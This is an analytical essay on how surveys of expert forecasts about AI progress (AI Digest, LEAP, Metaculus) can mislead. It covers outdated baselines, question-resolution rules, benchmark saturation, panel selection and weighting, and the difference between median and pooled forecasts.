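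A minimum for the surprise is easier to defend than an exact figure. A best score can't fall, so a forecaster whose median for 2030 was 33% can't consistently have given more than a 50% chance of reaching 33% by the end of 2026. The result was therefore at least 1 bit of surprise for that person. With a median of 14% for 2026, the surprise was probably well over 1 bit, but the published medians aren't enough to calculate the exact figure.

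### Outdated baselines

Respondents to AI Digest's 2025 survey saw several starting values that were wrong or soon out of date, some too high and others too low.

The survey listed the best Cybench score as 35%. The US government's AI Safety Institute had found that OpenAI's o1 scored 45%, but AI Digest didn't know this while the survey was running. How much the low baseline contributed to the gap between the 62% forecast and the 82% result depends on how respondents used it.

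| Reasoning that leads from 35% to 62% | Same reasoning from 45% | Remaining miss |
|---|---|---|
| Add 27 points | 72% | 10 points |
| Multiply the score by 1.77 | 80% | 2 points |
| Cut the share of failed tasks by 42% | 68% | 14 points |

The better baseline could account for 6 to 18 points. The lower end is more plausible, because multiplying a score stops making sense as it gets near 100%, and because many respondents argued from how hard the tasks were and may not have used the baseline at all. If someone would have forecast 62% whatever the starting score, correcting the baseline makes the forecast look worse, because it implies a gain of 17 points from the true starting score and the actual gain was 37.

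The revenue question had a similar flaw, since it showed $4.7 billion when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. When people forecast by multiplying the starting value by a growth factor, the miss splits into two factors:

$$\frac{\text{outcome}}{\text{forecast}} = \frac{\text{true start}}{\text{start shown}} \times \frac{\text{actual growth}}{\text{expected growth}}.$$

The outcome was 1.9 times the median forecast. The starting figure was too low by a factor of 1.36, and the growth that the median implied, 3.4 times, was too low by a factor of 1.4. By this calculation, the two errors contributed almost equally to the shortfall. Epoch AI's own correction looks smaller because it multiplied the true starting figure by only 3. Multiplying by the median's implied 3.4 gives $21.8 billion, which closes about 40% of the dollar gap between the median forecast and the outcome.

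This probably overstates the effect of the baseline. The survey's background notes also included OpenAI's projection that it would take in $11.6 billion in 2025. A respondent could have added a few billion to that for growth during the year and for the other two companies, and arrived at about $16 billion without using the $4.7 billion.

The question's notes contained nearly everything needed for an accurate baseline, but respondents had to notice that the OpenAI figure was out of date and extrapolate from it. The notes gave $1.6 billion for December 2023 and $3.6 billion for August 2024, which is growth of 2.25 times in eight months. Four more months at that pace would bring OpenAI to $5.4 billion by the end of 2024, and Epoch AI's later estimate was $5.5 billion.

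On FrontierMath, people who answered after o3 started from a score that was too high. The 24% came from OpenAI's own testing, but the question resolved on Epoch AI's tests, which often give lower scores. Epoch AI's best score for o3 was about 18.7%. If the late group expected the score to rise by 27 points, starting from 18.7% would have lowered its median from about 51% to about 46% and halved its overestimate. If it expected the score to roughly double, its median would have been about 40%. Epoch AI attributes the overestimate to people reading too much into o3. That may be right, but some of them were relying on a score that wasn't comparable with the final one.

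The survey first gave 55% as its reference figure for SWE-bench Verified, and AI Digest updated its reference figures several weeks later. Some respondents still reasoned from 55%, while others used o3's 71.7%. Binksmith and colleagues later explained that the o3 score didn't count because it was the best of five attempts and the question allowed only one. The best score that counted in December 2024 was 62%, so some respondents started 7 points too low and others nearly 10 points too high. The median forecast of 88% combines the two errors in unknown proportions.

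### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to record the time of each answer. AI Digest did this and could separate the answers from before and after o3, even though the organisers could not have known in November that they would need to. LEAP's public summaries give one median per wave. If the institute kept the submission times, it could still publish separate medians for Wave 4 before and after 11 December and for Wave 8 before and after 8 May, with little work.

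Splitting a wave by time stamp can leave small groups. If 10% of Wave 8's experts answered after 8 May, there would be only a few dozen of them, and their median would be about three times as uncertain as the whole panel's. A month-long wave can also contain several releases, and someone who chooses where to split it after seeing the outcome can make the forecasters look better or worse. Publishing weekly medians would remove that choice. Time stamps also don't show what respondents had read, as the SWE-bench rationales make clear, so organisers should store the version of the background notes each respondent saw and date each baseline.

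Shorter windows reduce the problem because they are less likely to include a notable AI release. If such releases came at random, twice a month on average (an illustrative rate), the chance that a window contained none would be about 3% for AI Digest's 52 days, 13% for Wave 4's 31 days, 23% for Wave 8's 22 days and 63% for a single week. Even a one-week window would have about a 37% chance of including a release.

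A shorter window would bring in fewer answers, because busy people may not find the time for a LEAP survey within a week. Those who do may be the ones who follow AI most closely. Losing half of the panelists at random would make the median about 40% more uncertain, which matters much less than the 40-point gap between the groups in AI Digest's survey. It would matter more if the missing half were all economists. Organisers could keep the long window for slow-moving questions, such as those on electricity or employment, and give the one benchmark question in each wave its own shorter window. They could also close a benchmark question as soon as a major release appears, store the answers, and reopen it as a new question with a new baseline. AI Digest updated its baselines in December 2024, but its headline median still pooled the answers from before and after the update.

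Asking again just before a release would give the cleanest measure of how much the release surprised people, as the previous day's price does on a prediction market. The main obstacle is that outsiders rarely know the date. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2, it said it expected to release a version for its coding tool "in the coming weeks", which is about as much warning as the public tends to get. Emailing panelists to ask for an updated forecast that day would also strongly suggest that something was about to happen, and they would raise their answers because of the email.

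Asking on a fixed schedule avoids the hint and keeps the latest forecast no older than the interval between rounds. At LEAP's current rates, one question costs about $30 per expert and $15 per superforecaster, if the fee is spread evenly over the five or six questions in a survey. Asking the 277 experts and 58 superforecasters who completed Wave 2 would cost about $9,300 per round, or roughly $111,000 for a year of monthly rounds on one benchmark. That is a fifth of what LEAP's largest known grant provides per year. Each round would take a panelist about eight minutes. A smaller rotating group could answer every week for less, though its median would be noisier.

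## How a benchmark question is worded and settled

Benchmark forecasters predict a number that somebody will report and an organiser will accept under written rules. Even with an exact time stamp and an accurate baseline, this isn't quite a forecast of what AI can do. The rules can make a result surprising when forecasters were right about the technology, or make their forecasts look accurate when they were wrong about it.

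Careful forecasters start with a question's wording. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, describes how he does this. One LEAP question was about the share of US ride-hailing trips in vehicles that drive themselves at Level 4 or above, on a scale set by the engineering body SAE. Mayland first checked whether SAE was likely to redefine Level 4 by 2030. The baseline of 0.27% counted only Waymo, which publishes detailed figures, so he also considered whether Tesla, Uber and Lyft would publish equally detailed figures. He calls such details "almost legalistic" and thinks they can decide the outcome.

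### Attempts and cost

Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* copies AI Digest's 2025 rules for that benchmark in full. An AI system may use tools and supporting software, but it must not have a systematic unfair advantage over the people it is compared with. Running it must not cost more than the wages of a human who could do the task equally well. If the benchmark's answers have leaked into a model's training text and raised its score substantially, the organisers can adjust or disqualify the score.

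OpenAI's o3 fell foul of the rule on unfair advantages. Its 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified was the best of five attempts, and picking the best one requires running the benchmark's hidden tests, which an engineer fixing a real bug doesn't have. The effect of extra attempts depends on how erratic the model is. If it has a chance $p_i$ of solving problem $i$ on one attempt, its expected best-of-five score over $N$ problems is

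$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^5\right].$$

If o3 solved each problem either every time or never, the extra attempts added nothing and its one-attempt score was also 71.7%. If it had the same chance of solving every problem, its one-attempt score was only about 22%. The published figure is compatible with any one-attempt score between these two. The 22% is surely far too low, since some bugs are much harder than others, but AI Digest had no way to convert o3's result into one that its rules allowed.

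On RE-Bench, the same survey accepted the best of 128 attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set the starting score of about 0.6 this way, with half an hour for each attempt and an automatic scorer picking the best one on each task. Binksmith and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300, against $1,500 for a typical human's eight hours, so the result was within the cost limit. Treating RE-Bench differently is defensible, because its tasks give quick feedback on how well a solution works and the best human score, 1.27, was itself the best of eight runs. Still, someone who skimmed the rules could easily have assumed that one question's rule applied to another.

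The cost limit is also why AI Digest could only estimate o3's FrontierMath score, at 24%. Because the limit is tied to wages, a result that was too expensive one year is allowed the next as AI gets cheaper to run, so some of the rise in the best permitted score reflects falling prices.

Comparing scores obtained under different rules can make progress look slower than it was. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, and Lifland and Kokotajlo describe progress on the benchmark as surprisingly slow. The 72% is presumably o3's best-of-five score, and the gain from there was 2.5 points. Counting only single attempts, the best score in December 2024 was 62%, so the gain was 12.5 points. The 85% forecast was too high either way.

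### Who runs the test

The best score on a benchmark is the best published score. OpenAI reported that o3 solved 58% of the company's own professional hacking problems, up from 23% for o1, but by May 2025 nobody had published a Cybench score for o3. If nobody had ever run Cybench on o3, the record would have shown no progress.

The median forecast for RE-Bench was 1.1 and the outcome was 1.13, but how close the forecast really was is unknown because the outcome doesn't match the question. The question was about the average over the benchmark's original seven tasks, but according to Epoch AI the outcome covers only five of them and comes from one model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. If that model had scored 0.6 on both missing tasks, its seven-task average would have been 0.98, and if it had scored 1.5 on both, 1.24. The highest possible average also depends on which tasks are missing, because the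 tasks' estimated ceilings range from 1.25 to 2.53. It is 1.82 for all seven tasks and between 1.54 and 2.03 for five. Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if someone had tested them, so the forecast was more likely too low than too high.

Developers can also choose which problems to report on. A trader on Manifold's SWE-bench market complained that OpenAI gave its scores on 477 of the 500 problems. A score of 80% on 477 problems means about 382 solved, which would be between 76% and 81% on the full set, depending on the other 23. This difference matters when rival models are two points apart or a market has a boundary at 80%, but not much when scores are changing by 20 points a year.

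Correcting OSWorld's outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% moved AI from six points behind the computer science students, who completed 72.4% of the tasks, to just ahead of them. The correction would have changed the answer from no to yes on a question about whether AI would match the students by the end of 2025. Even the corrected comparison is unreliable, because the students took an older version of the test than the best AI did. OSWorld's makers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and have since rewritten about 10% of the instructions. Another 10% of tasks depend on live web pages, which can change.

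AI Digest tied its Cybench question to the 40 tasks published in August 2024, regardless of later changes to the benchmark. That rule would probably have been harder to enforce for OSWorld, since developers generally report scores on the current version. One organisation can also test the models itself under identical conditions, which makes the scores comparable but leaves out any it hasn't tested by the deadline.

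### Yardsticks that change

Four of the 2025 survey questions depended on OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were before it added safeguards. The company rated models low, medium, high or critical in four categories. In April 2025, three months after the survey closed, it replaced the scheme with one that tracks biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

| Category | Rating asked about | Median probability | Outcome | Surprise |
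|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Medium or higher | 60% | Yes | 0.7 bits |
| Model autonomy | Medium or higher | 65% | Yes | 0.6 bits |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | High or higher | 30% | Yes | 1.7 bits |
| Persuasion | High or higher | 40% | None | None |

Two of the questions had settled before the change, because OpenAI's Deep Research agent had reached medium on cybersecurity and its o3-mini model had reached medium on autonomy. The persuasion question could not settle, because OpenAI no longer rates persuasion under the scheme. Binksmith and colleagues expected to abandon the chemical and biological question too, because the new category was different, but by the time Epoch AI analysed the results, the organisers had settled it as yes. This was the largest surprise of the four, and the record would not have included it if they had abandoned the question as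 planned.

That question also shows how overlooking the word "or" can lead to a wrong forecast. A model rated high if it could help an expert develop a new kind of threat *or* if it gave someone with basic training enough help to create a known one. Many respondents argued that AI was unlikely to invent new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But the second condition was enough, and GPT-5.2 seems to have met it. Part of the surprise was about ability, because respondents underestimated how much AI could help non-experts, but those who considered only the first condition had also overlooked the other way a model could rate high.

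Company mergers can cause the same trouble. The survey's revenue question covered the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and left out Google and Microsoft because nobody could separate their AI revenue from the rest. xAI then bought the social network X, which has large revenues. AI Digest decided to count only an estimate of xAI's revenue from AI. This kept the question close to its original meaning, but meant that settling it depended partly on the organisers' judgement.

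### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near its ceiling that it no longer separates systems. Forecasting its future scores then means forecasting how many of its questions are faulty, which is unrelated to how good AI is at the task. One Manifold trader reasoned that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would probably pass 90% if 3% of the problems were flawed, but probably not if 7% were.

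Developers also lose interest in saturated tests. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, explains that CAIS replaced SWE-bench Verified on its public dashboard with the harder SWE-bench Pro. Developers had begun to switch too. The old test has 500 problems, all in Python, and the public part of the new one has 731 in four languages. A forecast for an abandoned benchmark may settle on an old score because nobody published a newer one, and forecasters who expected faster progress would then look wrong.

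LEAP's FrontierMath question may already have this problem. If the 94% score from September 2026 counts under LEAP's rules, the score can rise by at most six points by 2031. Forecasts of 95% and 99% for 2031 would then be almost the same prediction, even if the panelists who made them had different beliefs about AI's mathematical ability.

METR's time horizon has no fixed ceiling, but METR can only measure it if it has enough tasks that AI still fails. A shortage of such tasks helped widen the interval around Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate to between 5.3 and 66 hours. METR had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, as Cotra explains on Planned Obsolescence (2026). The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. METR had also estimated rather than measured many of the human times for long tasks.

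The February interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, spans about 3.6 doublings, or roughly two years of progress at the pace of 2019 to 2025. It contains the whole range of Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026, from 15 hours (the 20th percentile) to 40 hours (the 80th). The interval is too wide to tell whether Opus 4.6 had already passed Cotra's median of 24 hours.

More long tasks would narrow the interval, but Cotra suspects the measure itself may stop making sense. A one-hour debugging job is hard to share because each step depends on the one before, but a project that would take one person several months often consists of shorter jobs that a team can divide. An AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects by splitting them up, and its time horizon would jump without a matching increase in ability. One of Cotra's colleagues suggested using the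 calendar time a large team would need, which grows more slowly. Cotra expects splitting to work for many software projects but not all, since dividing a six-month project well might take two months.

By August 2026 Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) described the time horizon as having closely tracked Epoch's own capabilities index "before it saturated". METR's staff reported in November that these abilities had become harder to measure. Cotra had guessed in the spring that the true time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year if anyone could measure it. The AI Digest question on the doubling time and LEAP's question from Wave 8 must still settle on whatever METR publishes, so a low outcome would be poor evidence that progress slowed.

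### Questions that panelists settle themselves

Some outcomes have no agreed test. In its first wave, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of its panelists would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. In Wave 2, it used the same method to ask what share of its experts would agree in 2030 that particular weaknesses were still serious limitations of the best AI systems. The method gives the institute an outcome on which to base prizes for questions that would otherwise never settle.

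The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the answers as probabilities, writing in its summary that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. In November 2025 titotal and other readers objected that panelists had forecast a share of votes rather than a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

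Two invented panelists show how much the share of the panel expected to pick the rapid description can differ from the probability that the panel will judge progress to have been rapid. The first thinks there is a 23% chance that AI will advance so fast that everybody picks the rapid description, and a 77% chance that nobody will. The second is certain that the evidence will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will pick it. LEAP's squared-error scoring rewards reporting the average share a panelist expects, so both should answer 23%. For the first panelist, 23% is also the chance that the panel will judge progress to have been rapid, but the second thinks that chance is zero.

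The institute accepted the criticism and by early December 2025 had rewritten the result to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid description. Readers had taken the figure as a probability about AI, but it is a probability about opinions, equal to the chance that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose that description.

A panelist's choice in 2030 will also depend on how they read the descriptions. In the slow one, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Some critics thought this far too ambitious for the slowest option, while some panelists thought AI had already achieved it. No option described slower progress, although the wording "best matching" was meant to cover that case. LEAP has committed to running for at least three years from June 2025, so a new or much smaller panel may have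 to settle a question at the end of 2030, and any surprise in the result could then come from the change in who votes.

### Proxies

A proxy is a measurable score that stands in for something harder to measure. For example, RE-Bench stands in for AI research, but Epoch AI points out that its tasks are tidy and give fast feedback, while real research involves huge codebases and many jobs at once. A forecast of a proxy score reflects the forecaster's opinions about both AI and how easy the proxy is to beat.

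On LEAP's Wave 5 question about ForecastBench, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's superforecaster score by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033. The superforecasters' earlier date may not reflect a higher opinion of AI. Good Judgment points out that many of those who gave early dates also argued in their written rationales that beating the score wouldn't mean much.

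They had several reasons. The superforecasters' score comes from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer entirely different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty to compare them. Many questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where access to data matters more than judgement. New AI systems take the test every two weeks, and one respondent noted that a system would eventually pass by luck. If a system slightly worse than the superforecasters had a 5% chance of passing in each round, and the rounds were independent, the chance of at least one pass in a year would be $1 - 0.95^{26}$, or about 74%. Good Judgment adds that the benchmark does not test teamwork, revising forecasts over time, or deciding which questions to ask.

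In July 2026, about five months after the Forecasting Research Institute published the forecasts, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. If the best system, from the company Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%.

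The result weakens the objection about prediction-market questions. In early 2026 superforecasters were still far ahead on these, and Good Judgment stressed this lead because such questions depend more on judgement. By July, Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on these questions too. The objection about the 2024 baseline still stands. The institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned to collect new superforecaster answers in autumn 2026.

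Whether this settles the Wave 5 question depends on whether AI has beaten the superforecasters or only matched them. The institute says the evidence fits parity better than a win for AI. If it later counts 2026 as the year AI won, the outcome will carry more than 1 bit of surprise for the median member of each of the three groups, who gave AI less than an even chance of winning that early. Some of that surprise would be about AI passing a human score fixed in 2024, which it can do without being better than superforecasters are today.

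### The Millennium Prize question

LEAP's question on the Millennium Prize Problems has the widest gap between an ability and the rules for recognising it. In Wave 2, which ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025, LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving one of the problems by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert forecasts were 10%, 20% and 60%. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

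On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow. An internal AI system proved that a smoothly moving fluid can, in a finite time, develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result massive but controversial.

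On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes Alpöge as writing, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof." According to *黎曼猜想证明获认证* (Liu, 2026), the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed a day later that the proof was correct and that it proved the right statement, and several independent checking programs agreed.

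The LEAP question won't settle on either date, because the Clay Mathematics Institute must first recognise a solution. Clay requires three things:

- a proof published in a qualifying outlet
- at least two years since publication
- general acceptance among mathematicians

Because of the two-year wait, a yes for 2027 would have required a proof published by the end of 2025, less than four months after the survey closed. Mayland noticed this and answered 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The median expert's 10% for 2027 seems too high under these rules, since almost nothing could have made the answer yes. Many panelists were probably answering a looser question about whether AI would find a proof. Others mentioned the wait in their rationales and gave low forecasts because of it. The medians therefore combine answers to at least two questions, and how surprising the result is depends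 on which question a reader has in mind.

| Reading of the question | Outcome | Median expert's probability of it | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finds a correct proof by the end of 2027 | Yes, in 2026 | 10% | 3.3 bits |
| Clay recognises a solution by the end of 2027 | Almost certainly no | 90% | 0.2 bits |
| Clay recognises a solution by the end of 2030 | If yes | 20% | 2.3 bits |
| Clay recognises a solution by the end of 2030 | If no | 80% | 0.3 bits |

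Mayland's 2% was the worse forecast on the first reading, at 5.6 bits, but the better one on the reading in the question's rules. Anyone who uses the 10% to show that experts were astonished in 2026 is applying the first reading to a forecast that the institute collected under the question's rules.

AI could have solved two of the Millennium Prize problems in 2026 and LEAP could still record a no for 2030, because the Clay Mathematics Institute may not have recognised the proofs by then. Even if the waiting period began in September 2026, Clay couldn't recognise the Navier–Stokes proof before September 2028. Its only previous recognition, for the Poincaré conjecture, came about seven years after publication, and the same delay would put this one in 2033. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), Clay welcomed the Riemann proof but kept the rules and defended the "unhurried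 nature" of the evaluation. It expects that people will find it arduous to reach an understanding of the proof, which runs to about 17 million lines of Lean and might fill more than 250,000 pages as ordinary mathematics. Alpöge's public explanation is only a few pages long.

The rule on AI's contribution, which leaves mixed cases to a vote of five mathematicians, would probably cause less trouble. Alpöge chose the approach, and near the end Claude was advancing much faster than Alpöge, but Liu notes that the public record doesn't show which ideas came from whom. The Navier–Stokes case looks simpler because an AI system wrote the proof, though the proof's origins are disputed. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked with Alpöge for almost a year on closely related problems,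 partly using OpenAI's tools. Buckmaster asked whether their sessions had been used in training and says the question went unanswered. OpenAI says that nobody at the company saw the pair's work before it was public, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its tools helped improve its models.

Some panelists had expected part of this. Those with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and might need a year and a half. His estimate was about two months too early, and a different company solved the problem. Those with low forecasts cited Clay's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about such problems. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set its system to work on all six open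 problems, with as many as 10,000 AI agents working at once. Its researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

A similar question with different rules could settle years earlier. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work alone, but the proof only has to be published in a peer-reviewed journal, with no two-year wait. At one point its 18 forecasters' median date was August 2035, and they gave a 27% chance of a date before 2030. The Navier–Stokes proof could satisfy it as soon as a journal accepts a paper, if the organisers decide that the AI was independent. The Riemann proof probably couldn't satisfy it.

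### What nobody asked

Organisers can only measure surprise about the questions they choose, and they tend to choose what is easy to define. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra checked ten milestones forecast in January, two in each of five areas. By mid-August AI was well ahead of the forecasts in mathematics, somewhat ahead in playing and designing games, and roughly on track in making videos and organising events. On average, AI was reaching the milestones about 30% to 50% faster than Cotra had expected. That average depends on the mix of milestones, since Cotra would have looked far too cautious if all ten had been in mathematics but about right if all ten had been about organising events.

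Cotra also notes that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI, because a clear goal helps the system as well as the judge. If so, benchmark questions over-represent the abilities that improve fastest, and forecasters who seem to underestimate AI on them might not underestimate it elsewhere.

Vague milestones are also hard to settle. One of Cotra's was that an AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. The two AI models that helped with the scoring gave different answers, one that this had probably happened without anyone documenting it and the other that it probably hadn't happened. Another was an AI writing a paper good enough for a leading journal. AI had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions by then, but readers doubted that it could explain the work well enough to write the paper. Cotra called the forecast ambiguous, though "beaten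 in spirit".

The organisers' interests also affect which questions are asked. The AI Futures Project says the 2026 survey covers the developments it considers most important to track. Epoch AI suspects that the 2025 respondents did worse on questions about real-world effects partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer. A shortage of data also makes such questions harder to write.

Epoch AI lists several abilities that could matter a great deal but that benchmarks barely cover, such as guiding a less-skilled technician through a factory machine repair, or improving with practice. It built a test for improvement with practice in which models play the same long board game repeatedly, and so far they have shown little or no improvement. If a model starts to learn, the scores will show when it happened, but nobody will be able to say how surprising it was unless someone has already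 recorded a forecast.

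## Whose expectation it is, and how many forecasts become one

When people say an AI result surprised the experts, they usually mean it beat the median forecast of the experts who answered a survey. That claim depends on who answered and how the organisers combined the answers. LEAP is the best place to check both, because Murphy and colleagues published figures on whom they invited, who replied and how they combined the replies.

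### Who accepted the invitation

Two groups were well out of proportion among the experts who answered LEAP's first survey. The first is people with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement about using money and careers to do as much good as possible, many of whose members work on the dangers of AI. They made up 14% of the experts invited and 28% of those who responded. The second is staff of top AI labs, who made up 18% of those invited and 8% of those who responded. Experts with ties to Effective Altruism were therefore about 2.4 times as likely to take part as other experts, and lab staff were about 0.4 times as likely. (These ratios are rough, since some respondents joined through later invitations or referrals.)

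The institute deliberately defined ties broadly. It counted people whose employers had received money linked to the movement, and everyone whose work focuses on AI safety, so 28% is an upper bound. Other differences between respondents and invitees were modest. Respondents were 37 on average, compared with 40 for invitees. The top-cited computer scientists among respondents averaged 120,000 citations, compared with 148,000 among invitees.

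These imbalances matter only if the groups forecast differently, which they might. In AI Digest's survey, Epoch AI found higher FrontierMath forecasts among people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030, so the mix of views in a panel can move its median. LEAP's two imbalances could also have opposite effects. If both groups expect faster progress than other experts, having too many Effective Altruists would raise the panel's forecasts and having too few lab staff would lower them.

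### Reweighting the panel

The institute corrects the mix by raking, the most common way of weighting opinion polls. Raking adjusts respondents' weights one characteristic at a time. If 28% of respondents have Effective Altruist ties and the target is 14%, the pollster halves their weights and raises everyone else's to keep the total the same. Doing the same for lab staff moves the first share slightly off its target, so the pollster repeats the adjustments until every share is close to its target. LEAP rakes on seven characteristics (age, gender, continent, education, experience, Effective Altruist ties and lab affiliation) and gives its four fields equal weight.

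Suppose 100 people respond, and the only characteristics are Effective Altruist ties and lab jobs. The overlap of two people is invented, but the other shares are LEAP's. One round of raking produces these weights:

| Respondents | Number | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lab staff with ties | 2 | 1.10 |
| Lab staff without ties | 6 | 2.63 |
| Others with ties | 26 | 0.45 |
| Others without ties | 66 | 1.07 |

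Lab staff now count for 18% of the total and people with ties for 13.8%, almost exactly on target. One lab employee without ties counts as much as six people with ties who work elsewhere. Uneven weights also make the result less precise. The usual estimate of how many equally weighted answers would be as informative is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2},$$

which is about 80 here, so the correction costs about a fifth of the sample. In LEAP itself, the weighted shares came out at 12% for Effective Altruist ties and 16% for lab staff.

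The weights hardly changed LEAP's results. Murphy and colleagues compared each median forecast with and without them, and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the individual forecasts. The typical change was zero in all three waves, and the largest among experts in Wave 1 was 0.24 standard deviations. On a question such as FrontierMath in 2030, where the middle half of the experts' medians ran from 60% to 90%, that would be about five percentage points. The effect is small partly because the four fields gave similar answers, so changing their shares made little difference. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between fields were statistically significant, and chance would produce about 20.

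But raking only corrects for characteristics that the pollster knows about everyone invited. It assumes that the lab staff who answered think like those who didn't. Fewer than 30 of LEAP's experts represent all the lab staff, and if the busiest people or those closest to unreleased models declined, doubling the weight of the others wouldn't make up for their missing opinions. Epoch AI's comparison suggests that people's expectations of when human-level AI will arrive affect their benchmark forecasts, but the institute can't weight by those expectations because nobody knows what the people who ignored the invitation believe.

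The institute also chose the weighting targets. Industry staff were 36% of the experts invited and policy researchers 16%, but each field counts for a quarter of the reported result. This is a sensible way to stop the field with the most invitations from dominating. It also makes LEAP's expert median depend on the institute's choice of weights, and other reasonable weights might give a different median. The institute's tests of whether experts and the public differ use the unweighted answers, so they compare slightly different groups from those in the headline figures.

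Drop-out can change the panel again after the first survey. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between Wave 1 and Wave 2, and by another 4% between Wave 2 and Wave 3. If a share $d$ of a panel leaves and everyone who leaves was below the median, the new median is the old panel's percentile $0.5 + d/2$. A 23% loss of this kind would move the median to between the old 61st and 62nd percentiles, which for FrontierMath in 2030 would raise the experts' median from 75% to about 82% even if nobody changed their mind. A 23% loss entirely from above the median would lower it to about 68%. Actual drop-out is probably much less one-sided. Giving the fields equal weight corrects for policy researchers leaving faster than economists between Waves 2 and 3 (7.2% against 1.7%), but not for any difference between the economists who stayed and those who left.

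Another doubt is whether the public's lower forecasts come from carelessness. Murphy and colleagues checked this by taking 832 members of the public who had answered 24 short-term forecasting questions in an earlier project and splitting them into a more accurate group and a less accurate group of equal size. Across 68 forecasts about AI progress, the two groups were statistically indistinguishable on half, the more accurate group expected less progress on 28%, and it expected more on the rest. So the gap between the public and the experts probably doesn't come from the public's weakest forecasters, though skill at predicting next month's temperatures or share prices may be weak evidence of skill at predicting AI.

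### The median and the pooled distribution

LEAP's headline figures are medians of medians. Each expert gives a 50th percentile, and the institute takes the median of these as the group's forecast. It does the same with the 25th and 75th percentiles. When Murphy and colleagues write that the median expert gives a 25% chance of something, they mean the median of all the experts' 75th (or 25th) percentiles. The "median expert" therefore combines several people's answers, and possibly nobody on the panel holds that exact forecast.

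The institute also calculates a pooled distribution, which is the average of everyone's probability distributions. If $F_i(x)$ is the probability that panelist $i$ gives to a score below $x$, and $w_i$ is that panelist's share of the total weight, then

$$F(x) = \sum_i w_i F_i(x).$$

The result is what someone would believe if they knew that one panelist was right but had no idea which.

A simple case shows how much the choice matters. Half of a panel expects a score of 40 and half expects 80, and each person spreads their probability evenly over the five points on either side. The median forecast is 60. (Any number from 40 to 80 divides the panel equally, and the usual convention takes the midpoint. One more person in either half would move the median all the way to 40 or to 80.)

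| Outcome | Error of the median | Pooled chance of a result within 5 points | Who was surprised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 points | 0% | Everyone |
| 80 | 20 points | 50% | The half who expected 40 |

If the score is 60, the median looks perfect, although every panelist had ruled that result out. If it is 80, the median looks badly wrong, and someone may write that experts didn't expect the result, although half of them had predicted it almost exactly.

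Reporting a range doesn't solve the problem if the range also comes from medians. The panelists' 25th percentiles are 37.5 and 77.5, with a median of 57.5, and their 75th percentiles are 42.5 and 82.5, with a median of 62.5. The published range would be 57.5 to 62.5, which suggests a panel confident of a score near 60, but the middle half of the pooled distribution runs from 40 to 80. Murphy and colleagues rightly warn against reading the range between median quartiles as a confidence interval. LEAP's real figures show a milder version of the same effect. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the experts' median quartiles are 9% and 28%, while the quartiles of the pooled distribution are 7.3% and 34.6%.

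Even the pooled distribution can mislead when forecasters fall into two camps. It gives a 50% chance to a score of 60 or more, so by the usual measure a score of 60 is only 1 bit of surprise, even though nobody thought it possible. Measuring surprise on a divided panel requires either the chance of a result near the outcome, as in the table, or a scoring rule such as Metaculus's, which uses the height of the probability curve at the outcome.

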